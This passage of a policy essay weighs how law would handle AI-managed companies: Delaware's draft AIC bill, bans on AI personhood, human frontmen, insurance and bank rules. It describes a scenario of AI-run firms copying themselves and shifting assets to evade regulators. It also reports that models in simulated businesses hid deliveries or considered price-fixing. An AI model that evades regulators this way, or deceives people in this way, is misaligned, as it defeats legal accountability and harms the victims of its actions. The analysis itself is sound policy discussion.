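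Comer's objection may apply in part to ordinary LLCs, since their owners already have a liability shield. But a human manager who defrauds a customer or ignores a safety rule can be personally liable, and may go to prison. A company managed by an AI has no human manager to sue or prosecute. Victims would lose little money as a result, because few managers could pay a large judgment, but the law would lose a deterrent. But Delaware has no minimum capital for an ordinary LLC, so someone with a claim against an AIC might be more likely to get paid than someone with a claim against a human-run LLC with an empty bank account.

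Comer's inquiry may not last long, because his party will lose its committee chairs when Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The bill is still a draft. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it, and there was no sign by early December that this had changed. Spotlight Delaware expects the bill to be introduced in 2027. It would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it creates a tax.

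### Bans on AI personhood

Some states have gone in the opposite direction. At least four explicitly prohibit AI personhood, according to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are among them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that states have broad discretion over which entities count as legal persons, so Delaware and Utah can set different rules.

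These bans on AI personhood would prevent an AI from owning the wholesaler but would do little to stop it from running the firm. The wholesaler is the legal person that owns the warehouse and signs the leases, so its AI manager needs no rights of its own, just as the software that runs a bank's cash machines needs none.

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would prohibit an AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. If it passed, an Ohio wholesaler would need a human with the title of manager, but that person could still follow an AI's advice on every decision. If Delaware allowed AI managers, Ohio would have to decide whether to let Delaware companies that had them do business in the state.

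There is still a good reason not to make AIs legal persons. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. After a crash, the manufacturer could tell the victim to sue the car, which owns nothing. A victim suing an AI-run company with no money would be no better off, so the capital rules in Delaware's draft matter more than how the law classifies the AI.

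### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre also warn in their paper that AI-run companies could avoid the law by multiplying, a warning that was widely noticed in December 2026. Markovic (2026) describes their scenario in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. Thousands of "machine corporations" register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises organisations governed by software, and do business in America and Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves its assets to sister companies and founds new ones to hold them.

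Human criminals already do this with shell companies, but they need lawyers, paperwork and people they trust. AI could make each step almost free. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a simpler version, in which a company creates another company to break the law on its behalf and then cease to exist.

Hoel and Aguirre also argue that punishment deters a machine corporation less than one run by a human. If breaking a safety rule would earn a firm $100,000 and carries a 20% chance of a $300,000 fine, the expected fine is $60,000, so a firm that seeks only profit breaks the rule. A human manager also risks prison. If she would give up $250,000 to avoid it, a 20% chance of prison adds $50,000 to the expected penalty, for a total of $110,000, and she obeys. If the firm has only $50,000 to lose, the expected fine falls to $10,000.

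This example assumes that the AI cares only about profit and that no human is behind it. Some models in the simulated vending businesses hid deliveries or considered fixing prices, but others refused. A human owner who knew about the crime could go to prison, although prosecutors would have to prove that she knew. Markovic notes that the evidence might be buried in millions or even billions of logged documents.

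Delaware's draft bars one AIC from being the member of another, but it does not seem to stop an AIC from forming an ordinary Delaware LLC, which could then be the member of a second AIC. This hardly matters inside the sandbox, because the committee has to approve every new company. But Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move AICs out of the sandbox and into ordinary law if the test goes well. AICs could then multiply much more easily unless the legislature closed the gap.

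### A human who only signs

Hoel and Aguirre think that no company should operate without a known person who really controls it and answers for its actions. Many people assume that the law will require something like this and so keep humans in charge of firms. Byrnes replies that a human frontman can sign the paperwork while an AI makes the decisions.

Byrnes is right about current law, which mostly concerns whether a person holds the office of director, not whether she does the job. People have long lent their names to companies. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, served as directors of thousands of British companies they knew almost nothing about. An English court eventually disqualified one man who had held more than a thousand directorships. Courts can therefore punish a frontman who does nothing, but it would be much harder to prove that a director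 of ten companies had merely agreed with her AI every time.

The law could make frontmen more expensive by holding directors personally liable for an AI's mistakes. If each firm had a 1% chance a year of costing its director $500,000, a sensible person would want at least $5,000 a year per firm. She would charge less to sign for a reliable AI and refuse to sign for a reckless one. But a frontman with no savings has little to lose from a lawsuit, so firms would look for such people. Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to play the accountable human.

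Even an honest director might not be able to keep up with an AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the person liable for an agent is usually absent when it acts, and that a single agent working at machine speed can already do more than she can supervise. If the agent creates copies, she becomes responsible for those too, and current law requires no record of what authority each copy has.

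The law therefore gives good reason to expect that a person will own the firm or hold an office in it, but little reason to expect that she will make the decisions. The objection that law will keep humans in charge is strongest in trades such as banking, where regulators approve the people at the top and expect them to explain their decisions, and weaker for firms without such a regulator, such as an online seller of brake cables.

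### What the law adds to the cost

Law also affects the costs of AI-run firms. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. The wholesaler would have to pay for its AI's mistakes and would want insurance.

Suppose an AI manager has a 2% chance each year of causing $800,000 of harm to other people (these figures are invented). The expected harm is $16,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $24,000 to cover it. An uninsured company with only $50,000 to lose would expect to pay $1,000 a year, and its victims would bear the other $15,000. Without compulsory insurance or a large capital requirement, limited liability would make careless AI managers look cheaper than they are.

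The table adds this insurance and some other legal costs to the $20,000 that the AI manager cost in the earlier example. Only the tax comes from Delaware's draft.

| Extra cost for the AI-run wholesaler | Per year |
|---|---|
| Insurance against the AI's mistakes | $24,000 |
| An accountable human, two hours a week at $50 an hour | $5,200 |
| Keeping $50,000 in reserve instead of investing it at 6% | $3,000 |
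| Annual tax on an AIC | $1,000 |
| Total | $33,200 |

The AI would now cost $53,200 a year, less than half of the human manager's $120,000. A firm run by the AI would break even at a surplus of about $125,800, up from $88,900, while a firm with the human manager needs $180,000. But the human would be the better choice at surpluses above $668,000, down from $1 million. Legal costs like these would narrow the range of firms that AI could profitably manage, but they would not protect the smallest human-run firms.

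Insurance could cost much more if many firms used the same AI. An insurer that covered a thousand such wholesalers would collect $24 million a year in premiums. If their AI managers all made the same mistake at once, the insurer would owe $800 million. It would have to hold very large reserves, charge far higher premiums or refuse to cover more than a few firms with the same model. Insurers might therefore do more than company law to limit how many firms use the same AI manager.

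Banks are another obstacle. Under a federal rule in force since 2018, an American bank that opens an account for a company generally has to identify one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it. An AI-run firm would have to name a person, so it would again need a frontman. The investor Mark Cuban has suggested that a state let people form companies with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to keep a steady value. Such a company might not need a bank, but the wholesaler's suppliers and drivers would probably want ordinary money. Hoel and Aguirre would use international rules against money laundering to cut machine corporations off from banks altogether.

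A law that required a person to approve individual decisions would burden a firm much more than any of this. Checking all 4,000 of the wholesaler's prices, at ten seconds each, would take the founder 11 hours every night. If she had to approve only dismissals, large purchases and new lines of business, she might need an hour or two a week, and the AI would still run the firm.
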